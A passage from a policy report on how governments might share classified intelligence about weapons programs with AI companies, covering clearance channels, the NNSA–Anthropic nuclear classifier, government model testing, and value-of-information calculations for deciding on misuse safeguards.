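| Published bound | The programs an agency knows of, and a guess at how many it misses | A maximum number | Anyone, if more programs later come to light |
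| Estimate made by government | Everything the agencies hold, and company data if they can get it | A figure or a risk level | Overseers with clearances |

### How each channel would work

To clear a company's staff, a government investigates the people the company proposes, has them sign a nondisclosure agreement and briefs them in a secure room. Cleared staff may then argue for stronger safeguards or a higher estimate of the attempt rate, but they can't tell uncleared colleagues why.

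A government agency testing an AI model could use intelligence on adversaries to choose its questions. If it knew which step was holding up an adversary's weapons program, it could check whether the model helped with that step and, if so, tell the company only that the risk was too high, without naming the country or the step. The company might still work out the step by submitting several versions of the model and comparing the verdicts.

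Analysts produce a declassified summary by rewriting a secret report without the details that could expose a source. The shareable text begins at what agencies call the "tear line".

A published bound might read "almost certainly no more than ten groups are seriously pursuing a biological weapon". An agency couldn't simply publish the number it knows about, because agencies have missed programs before, including Aum Shinrikyo's. Suppose it knows of two groups and, judging by past cases, detects about half. If it starts with no view on the total, the probability that there are n groups is

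C(n, 2) × 0.5^(n+1)

where C(n, 2) is the number of ways to pick two groups out of n. Added up from n = 2, these probabilities pass 95 percent at n = 10, which is the level for "almost certain" on the American scale. An agency that detected four groups in five could publish a maximum of five.

A modeler could use such a bound directly. If each of ten groups made one serious attempt every ten years, N would be at most 1. In the earlier illustration, where a chatbot raised small groups' chance of success from 1 to 2 percent and a success killed 10,000 people, AI would then add at most 100 expected deaths a year. From the public record alone, the modeler couldn't rule out 200. But the bound depends on the agency's estimate of its detection rate, which it has to infer from programs that eventually came to light.

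The State Department's compliance report is the nearest published equivalent for states, but it doesn't set a maximum on the number of weapons programs because some findings stay in secret annexes. Publishing a maximum could also help a government with a hidden program. If the figure were lower than the number of programs that government knew to exist, it would learn that at least one had gone undetected, perhaps its own.

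If government agencies made the whole estimate, the secrets would not have to leave government. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, would have intelligence, defense and health agencies work with the national laboratories to set hazard levels for AI models and publish them within six months. Its examples are the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Both rate what a material or pathogen could do, regardless of who wants it. Hazard levels built the same way could leave out the attempt rate, as company thresholds do, even though the agencies have access to the intelligence.

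### What existing partnerships share

The best-documented partnership is between Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for American nuclear warheads. NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024 to see whether people could misuse it for nuclear weapons work, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

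After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team could see, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. Because NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic would not share users' conversations, they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. It flagged 94.8 percent of the weapons-related prompts and none of the harmless ones. Once in use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool identified as harmless by analyzing them together.

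This account describes only technical weapons knowledge. NNSA may have considered past bomb programs when it chose the signs, but Anthropic does not describe receiving any information about who wants a nuclear weapon today.

The main American body for testing AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was previously called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, until June 2025, the AI Safety Institute. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified settings. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions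 with safeguards reduced or removed.

Experts from more than ten agencies advise on these evaluations through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, so some participants probably know a good deal about adversaries. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes members contributing expertise, equipment and test methods and carrying out joint risk assessments, but it does not mention briefing companies on foreign programs.

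The information made public is again technical. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the center developed with the company Scale AI. The government chose the subject. About 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and they usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. The results bear on P, an attacker's chance of success.

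President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), calls for classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold, and agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order sets up no such process for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

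The administration has also limited what the public sees. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they implemented the order. Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that by September 10 the White House had still not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

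A presidential memorandum of June 5 comes closest to promising companies intelligence about adversaries. Mondaq reports that it gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies, which would include sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff. That period ended on October 3. The partnerships are meant to protect AI technology, so the intelligence would mostly concern spies and hackers. It would help a company decide how well to guard its model weights, but would not help it estimate how many groups want a pathogen.

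Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute may well see intelligence on weapons programs, but the institute's published findings are about what models can do. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* says that Microsoft also has an agreement with the institute. Testing agreements don't show, however, that Britain tells companies anything about adversaries.

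### Joint teams of cleared people

In February 2026, Hersman and Nelson proposed teams of people with security clearances, drawn from government and industry, who would combine government intelligence with the companies' data. By July, Hersman had developed this into a proposal for an "AI Threat Fusion Center" that would start with biological risks. The center would test models against classified information, write joint assessments and give companies a regular way to report suspicious users. She writes that a two-way classified channel is "missing today", which is consistent with the public documents.

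Combining the two kinds of evidence could settle cases that neither side can settle alone. In the earlier example, an analyst who thought one project in 20 served a weapons program raised that estimate to about 14 percent after learning a suspicious detail from a company's chat logs. Suppose an agency also knows something about the laboratory's director that is ten times as common in weapons projects as in others. The odds rise from 3:19 to 30:19, a probability of about 61 percent. The calculation is valid only if the two clues are independent, which they wouldn't be if the agency's published findings had first made the company suspicious.

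Hersman would have companies share only threat-relevant material, such as high-risk prompts and patterns of suspicious behavior, and exclude identifiable user logs. This protects innocent users, but an agency would need the name of an institute to match a company's case with its own files, so someone would have to decide when a suspicion was strong enough to reveal the name.

Her center would rely on a small core of cleared experts, supplemented by one-time briefings for others and by tear-line summaries. It would need changes in law or legal protection, because a company that passes on weapons-related findings can break export control rules and face criminal liability. She argues that companies are currently safer staying silent. Companies that pool information might also face antitrust complaints.

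*After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), instead proposes making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence the central point for information on AI risks. That office already coordinates the intelligence agencies, so less would have to be built from scratch. But its 2026 annual threat assessment covered AI and weapons of mass destruction in separate chapters, and a hub inside government would not by itself give a company's modelers any information.

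### Who could check the result?

Outsiders can't recalculate an estimate that rests on secret intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this objection to the executive order, under which the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the process, because they have secure buildings and cleared staff and don't depend on AI companies for money.

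Such centers could catch a technical mistake, but the Defense Department funds them, so they would be in a weaker position to contradict it about how dangerous an enemy is. They would also need to see the raw files, where warnings like those about Curveball are kept.

An agency could let outsiders check part of the work by publishing the calculation and giving each secret input as a range. Readers could then see how much the answer depended on the secrets. If the answer hardly changed across the ranges, they would have little reason to worry about not seeing the exact values.

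A second objection is that agencies may shade their estimates to suit a policy. In October 2002 the CIA published a declassified paper on Iraq's weapons to accompany the secret estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public paper had dropped many of the caveats and had not named the agencies that disagreed. These omissions alone made the case for war look stronger. Today agencies could also face pressure to understate a threat, since an administration that wants AI companies to grow quickly may prefer a low estimate of misuse.

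The American analytic standards require judgments to be free of political considerations, though a rule can't guarantee that. Declassifying the disagreements along with the main judgment would be a more practical protection. A statement like "Two agencies think the number is much lower" seldom exposes a source, and it would have been useful in 2002.

### Decisions that nobody can explain

Suppose a company's adviser with a security clearance learns that a foreign program has just lost its only specialist in a certain field, so a new model would help it far more than anyone had assumed. She recommends delaying the release, but can't answer when her chief executive asks why. If a briefing is reassuring instead, the company may loosen its safeguards and tell customers, journalists and regulators only that it had good reasons.

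A company could let secret intelligence tighten its safeguards but never loosen them, so the public would never have to accept a riskier release on trust. The drawback is that the company would act on false alarms and be unable to relax its safeguards in response to well-founded reassurance. In late 2002, a company following this rule would have taken expensive precautions against Iraqi weapons that did not exist. If those precautions blocked questions from legitimate biologists, they would have hindered their work too.

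Cleared staff may also become less useful as public estimators. Anyone who has seen a secret figure must avoid hinting at it, so the safest number for them to publish is the one they would have published before the briefing.

### When the partners fall out

All of these channels except a purely public document need some trust between a government and the companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warned that voluntary information-sharing already faced hurdles and would probably be insufficient as companies had more to lose from openness. Two disputes in 2026 have since given them more to lose.

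Anthropic was the first company to put leading AI models on the government's classified networks, and it won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. Talks broke down after the company refused to lift its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued. The designation was still in force as of mid-November.

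Meanwhile, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to use their AI on classified networks. FedScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* lists them. The agreements don't entitle the companies to read intelligence, but working on classified networks usually requires cleared staff and secure facilities, which a channel for sharing intelligence would also need.

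In the second dispute, over release, the government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on June 12, then let them return on June 30 after an agreement. Hersman calls the government's handling seemingly punitive and arbitrary. She wants firewalls so that agencies can't use what a company shares to punish it, legal protection for companies that act in good faith, and a governing body with members from both sides. After the events of 2026, a company might doubt that a promised firewall would hold during a dispute about something else.

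The falling-out has not stopped all contact, since Anthropic still gave the authorities its findings on the chikungunya platform. But Anthropic has published more than any other company about suspected weapons research by its users, and a joint center without it would lack records that no other company could supply.

### Who is left out?

Even a center that worked well would reach few people. Hersman expects the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens, and she thinks spreading secrets widely through companies with many foreign employees would be neither realistic nor appropriate. Some AI developers are also based outside the United States, including Google DeepMind in London, Cohere in Canada and NAVER in South Korea.

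She suggests that allies could connect their own bodies to the American one, starting with Britain and perhaps later Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which already share intelligence with Britain and the United States. She expects the gap in knowledge to widen for most other governments, since few have access to the most advanced models either. A health ministry in Kenya or Brazil deciding how much to spend on epidemic preparedness would have to use the public record.

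American agencies are unlikely to brief DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models Boko Haram's units used alongside American ones. Its release decisions still affect the risk of misuse, because anyone can run its open models without the company's safeguards. A declassified summary or a published bound would reach DeepSeek, the Kenyan ministry and independent researchers on equal terms, but it would also reach the governments and groups it described.

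## When would secret intelligence change the answer?

Sharing secret intelligence requires cleared staff and secure rooms, and it puts sources at risk. It is worth doing only if it could change what the recipient does. A briefing has no practical value if the AI company receiving it would release the same model with the same safeguards whatever it learned.

Decision analysts study this under the name "value of information". Keisler, Chu and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information analysis*, reviewed published uses of the method from 1990 to 2011, in fields such as health care and environmental science. The most that any new fact could be worth is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). To find it, an analyst takes the expected loss from the best choice available now and subtracts the expected loss if the decision-maker could learn the truth before choosing:

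EVPI = min_a E[L(a, θ)] − E[min_a L(a, θ)]

Here θ is the unknown, a is an action, L is the loss, and E is the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* gives the same formula in terms of benefits. In its example, planners adopt a health policy if they expect it to prevent more than 500 strokes. A study that could only move their estimate to somewhere between 700 and 900 would have no value, however accurate it was.

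### What a briefing on the attempt rate is worth

In the earlier illustration, a chatbot added 20 deaths a year if small groups' attempt rate (N) was 0.2 a year, and 200 deaths if it was 2. Suppose an AI company gives the low rate a probability of 0.9 and the high rate 0.1. Suppose also that a safeguard would remove all the added harm but cost about $440 million a year in computing, staff and lost customers. That is equivalent to 50 deaths a year at $8.75 million per life, a figure that Righetti takes from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency.

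Without intelligence, the company expects 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 added deaths a year. That is less than 50, so it does without the safeguard. With perfect intelligence it would adopt the safeguard only when the rate was high, and its expected loss would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23. The intelligence is therefore worth 15 deaths a year, or about $130 million. At other prices for the safeguard, the same secret is worth more or less:

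| Cost of safeguard | Choice without intelligence | Expected loss without intelligence | Expected loss with perfect intelligence | Worth of the intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Adopt | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | Adopt | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 50 | Do without | 38 | 23 | 15 |
| 150 | Do without | 38 | 33 | 5 |
| 250 | Do without | 38 | 38 | 0 |

Secret intelligence is most useful when a safeguard costs about as much as the harm the company already expects. If the safeguard costs far less or far more, the company can decide whether to adopt it without knowing how often adversaries attempt misuse.

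The company only needs to know whether groups make more than one attempt every two years. AI adds 100 deaths per attempt, so above that rate, a safeguard that does as much harm as 50 deaths a year is worth having. An agency could answer yes or no, which would reveal less than giving the rate.

The weakest part of the calculation is the price of the safeguard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical, highly uncertain decisions because it struggles with public goods and with harms that nobody can quantify. Here the company pays for the safeguard but people outside it bear most of the risk, so a company that counted only its own losses might see no value in the briefing.

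### When the intelligence may be wrong

Suppose an agency reports a high rate in 80 percent of cases where the rate is high and in 10 percent of cases where it is low. After such a report, the probability that the rate is high is 0.08/0.17, or about 47 percent. The company then expects about 105 added deaths and adopts the safeguard. The reports are worth about 9 deaths a year instead of 15.

A worse agency catches half of the high cases and raises a false alarm in 30 percent of the low ones. Its reports are correct 68 percent of the time, but after an alarm the company still expects 48 deaths, which is less than the safeguard costs, so it should ignore every report. If it acted on the alarms, its expected loss would be 38.6, slightly higher than with no reports.

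Agencies have often missed threats, as they did with Aum Shinrikyo. Suppose an agency never raises a false alarm but misses half of the high cases. If the safeguard costs 50, the agency's alarms are worth 7.5, half as much as perfect intelligence. If the safeguard costs 30, the company would adopt it without any intelligence, so a briefing helps only if it reassures the company enough to drop the safeguard. Perfect reassurance would be worth 9, but this agency's is worth only 0.5, because even after a quiet report the company should expect 29.5 deaths, just under the safeguard's cost of 30. In this case, a company that used secret intelligence to tighten its safeguards but never to loosen them would give up almost nothing.

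Accurate intelligence can also mislead if the attacker hasn't yet decided what to do. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine an attacker with two plans, A with a 30 percent chance of success and B with a 60 percent chance. A defender who expects the attacker to choose B spends the whole budget guarding against it. But if the attacker can first find out whether B would work, there is a 40 percent chance that he learns it wouldn't and switches to A. In their example, guarding only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget between A and B saves 576,000.

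The defender's probabilities were correct, but the attacker knew more by the time he chose. Chatbots make this worse for anyone who relies on a briefing about a group's plans, because the group can use them for research after the briefing. But if the attacker's research is too weak to change his mind, the defender is right to guard only against B.

### Three decisions

**Safeguards against novices.** In Righetti's scenario, an AI system would add 12,000 deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. If the true attempt rate were a hundredth of his estimate, well below his credible range, the system would still add about 120 deaths a year, valued at roughly $1 billion. A safeguard costing $440 million would be worthwhile in either case if it worked. Intelligence on the attempt rate would matter for much costlier measures, such as cutting off every biologist from a model.

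A more important unknown is whether AI really gives novices that much help, and laboratory trials can test that without any secrets.

Righetti expects the attempt rate to be harder to estimate than his other inputs, and even agencies with private data may lack a full count. According to an FBI document he quotes, US state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they have handled themselves, so some plots may appear only in local records.

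The attempt rate will matter more if AI models improve. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10 percent, and below 33,000 if only the share willing to make an attempt rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

Righetti cites an assessment from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that a "somewhat capable" group already has a 40 to 50 percent chance of succeeding with a pandemic pathogen, against at most 5 percent for novices. If that is right, AI could multiply such a group's chance by at most 2.5, and the number of expert-backed teams would matter more than the exact uplift. The failures of Aum and al-Qaeda suggest that the assessment is too high.

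Public sources show that about one group every twenty years has sought to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon. A secret report that such a group was now recruiting virologists would greatly raise the estimate. The change would matter because the safeguards at this level are burdensome, including protecting model weights from skilled thieves and restricting what professional scientists can ask.

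Hersman wants companies to use such intelligence to design their classifiers as well as to judge the risk. That would make it more valuable, because it could inform more decisions. Learning that a team prefers toxins to viruses may not change whether a company releases a model, but the company could make its classifier more sensitive to questions about toxins. But a briefing that mentions no teams should reassure the company only slightly, because agencies have often overlooked them.

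**Whether a model helps a state program.** Secret sources are the most likely to show how far a program has got and what it still lacks, although agencies have a poor record of assessing biological programs. In its summary of a 2026 workshop, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says that the dangers from state programs had seemed relatively clear two years earlier and that people now better appreciate the uncertainties (CGSR, 2026).

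An article summarized in a bibliography from CGSR (2026) argues that AI can lower some barriers, but that real-world testing and delivery are still the biggest practical bottlenecks. It recommends concentrating intelligence and defenses on a few capable and motivated states. If the article is right about the bottlenecks, a chatbot's advice would add little to most programs, and an agency watching test sites might be able to confirm that.

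Even perfect intelligence on the state's weapons program may not help the company much. In the earlier illustration, AI added 4,500 expected deaths a year for a program that had barely started and 500 for one with a working weapon. Suppose a safeguard has drawbacks as bad as 1,000 deaths a year. If it prevented all the added deaths, the company should adopt it in the first case but not the second, so the company's choice would depend on the intelligence. If the state could get nine-tenths of the same help from open models, the safeguard would prevent only 450 or 50 deaths a year, and the company should not adopt it in either case. A government could still use the intelligence, because it can also stockpile vaccines, restrict exports of equipment or confront the other state.

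| Decision | Unknown that matters most | Would secret sources hold it? | Could it change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against novices | Whether AI really helps them | No, but laboratory trials could show it | Mainly for very costly measures |
| Threshold for expert-backed teams | Whether such teams exist and what they lack | Sometimes | Yes, especially if a team is found |
| Help to a state program | How far along the program is | Partly, and less reliably for biology | More for governments than for companies |

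### Deciding without an attempt rate

A company without access to secret intelligence can choose a rule that doesn't need N. The most common one sets limits based on capability alone. In April 2026, OpenAI added safeguards to its GPT-5.5 model after tests showed that its hacking ability exceeded a preset level. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated network attack, completing it in six of ten runs, compared with two for GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's policy had no hacking threshold. Anthropic still limited access to its Mythos models, but OpenAI had made a promise that outsiders could check.

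The objection is that whoever sets the limit has already guessed at N, the number of would-be attackers. A limit that makes sense if a thousand people want to poison a city is needlessly strict if nobody does.

A second approach is to assume that a willing attacker exists, since one may be enough. This sets N to 1 for every kind of attack, which can reverse their ranking by expected deaths. Suppose a lone virus-maker has one chance in a thousand of killing 2.5 million people, and a group with a chemical weapon has an even chance of killing 100. The expected deaths per attempt are 2,500 for the virus and 50 for the chemical weapon. But if groups made eight chemical attempts a year and somebody tried to make a virus once a century, the expected deaths per year would be 25 for the virus and 400 for the chemical weapon.

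A company could instead publish the risk conditional on an attempt, P × H, and let officials with clearances multiply it by their own figure for N. That would divide the work sensibly, but Brown and Cox show that the chance of success given an attempt depends on the attacker's patience. An attacker who waits until he is nearly sure of success will succeed more often than one who strikes at the first opportunity, so the company has to assume something about how long he will wait. The conditional figure also leaves out anyone whom AI persuades to try.

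The most cautious approach is to plan for the worst plausible case. If the safeguard costs 50, the worst outcome is a loss of 50 with it and 200 without it, so the company adopts it. On the probabilities above, this costs 12 more a year on average than doing without, but it rules out a loss of 200. The company needs no probabilities for this approach, but it must decide which cases are plausible. If it added a rate of 20 attempts a year to the list, the worst loss without a safeguard would be 2,000, and almost any safeguard would look justified.

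Bergen (2026) writes in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that after September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney was so worried about a chemical or biological attack that he traveled with a full biohazard suit. Bergen suggests that officials who knew the history of such weapons in terrorists' hands might have been more skeptical.

Analysts have developed less extreme methods for deep uncertainty, where nobody can agree on the probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes robust decision making, which tests each option against many possible futures instead of a single best estimate. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments judge options by two criteria, value across many futures and inexpensive protection against the most severe ones, and review their plans whenever conditions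 reach agreed signposts. Disease surveillance would do well on the first criterion, since it helps against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents even if nobody attacks. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cautions that such methods remain largely untested for advanced AI.

Research on terrorism has also measured the value of intelligence by the regret it prevents. *Terrorist Signalling and the Value of Intelligence* (Arce and Sandler, 2007) models a government that can't tell whether a group is politically motivated or militant. The government may regret conceding to a political group that would not have attacked again, or refusing a militant group that then attacks on a larger scale. In the company's case, the equivalent regrets are 30 for an unnecessary safeguard (50 spent to prevent a loss of 20) and 150 for a missing one (200 lost when spending 50 would have prevented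 it). A company that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would adopt the safeguard.

Governments have made large decisions of this kind before. RAND, a research organization, recounts that after September 11 insurers were extremely uncertain about how often attacks would happen and how large they would be, and in most states they quickly excluded terrorism losses from most kinds of policy. In 2002 Congress agreed that the federal government would share the losses from major attacks. Congress did not need to know how often attacks would be attempted to make that decision, though the insurers had withdrawn largely because they didn't know.

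### Does ignoring likelihood misdirect effort?

Critics of counterterrorism policy think agencies make such decisions too easily. According to *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, agencies generally identify a possible harm and try to do something about it, without systematically asking how likely an attack is or how much their measures reduce the risk. The paper cites a 2010 National Research Council review that found no risk analysis methods at the Department of Homeland Security "yet adequate for supporting DHS decision making" on terrorism. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats*, Paté-Cornell and Guikema argue that countermeasures are hard to judge without putting some numbers on the threats.

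Hersman and Nelson similarly criticize AI companies for focusing on the lone terrorist with a virus. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, takes up their argument that more obvious threats get too little attention. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity* adds that few attackers are likely to make a virus, because they can't aim it and because a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper, quicker and more predictable for almost any practical goal.

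But Righetti chose to study lone virus-makers even after considering likelihood. He calculated that attacks with agents that don't cause epidemics would have to happen more than ten times a year, and kill more than 100 people each time, to reach 1,000 expected deaths a year. He makes an exception for anthrax on a scale that only a well-resourced group could manage. Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 300,000 people by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year. His answer depends heavily on rare disasters. Most of his sources imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but only 0.4 to 1.1 million if he leaves out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people.

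Even the lower averages would keep viruses near the top of the list, but they don't show that lone attackers deserve more attention than groups. Righetti chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able attackers today, so AI has more room to help them, and he says that groups and states need their own analysis. His numbers are therefore a stronger reply to the critics on viruses than on lone attackers.

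Planning for the worst does not require putting all resources into defending against one threat. In Brown and Cox's example, a heavy defense against one of two possible attack plans leaves a million people exposed to the other, while a light defense against both limits the loss to 200,000 whichever plan the attacker chooses. This result depends on their assumption that a light defense prevents 80 percent of the deaths and a heavy one 90 percent. If a company's first, fairly simple classifier for chemical weapons would stop nearly as much misuse as an elaborate one, the company should build the simple one before refining its virus classifier again.
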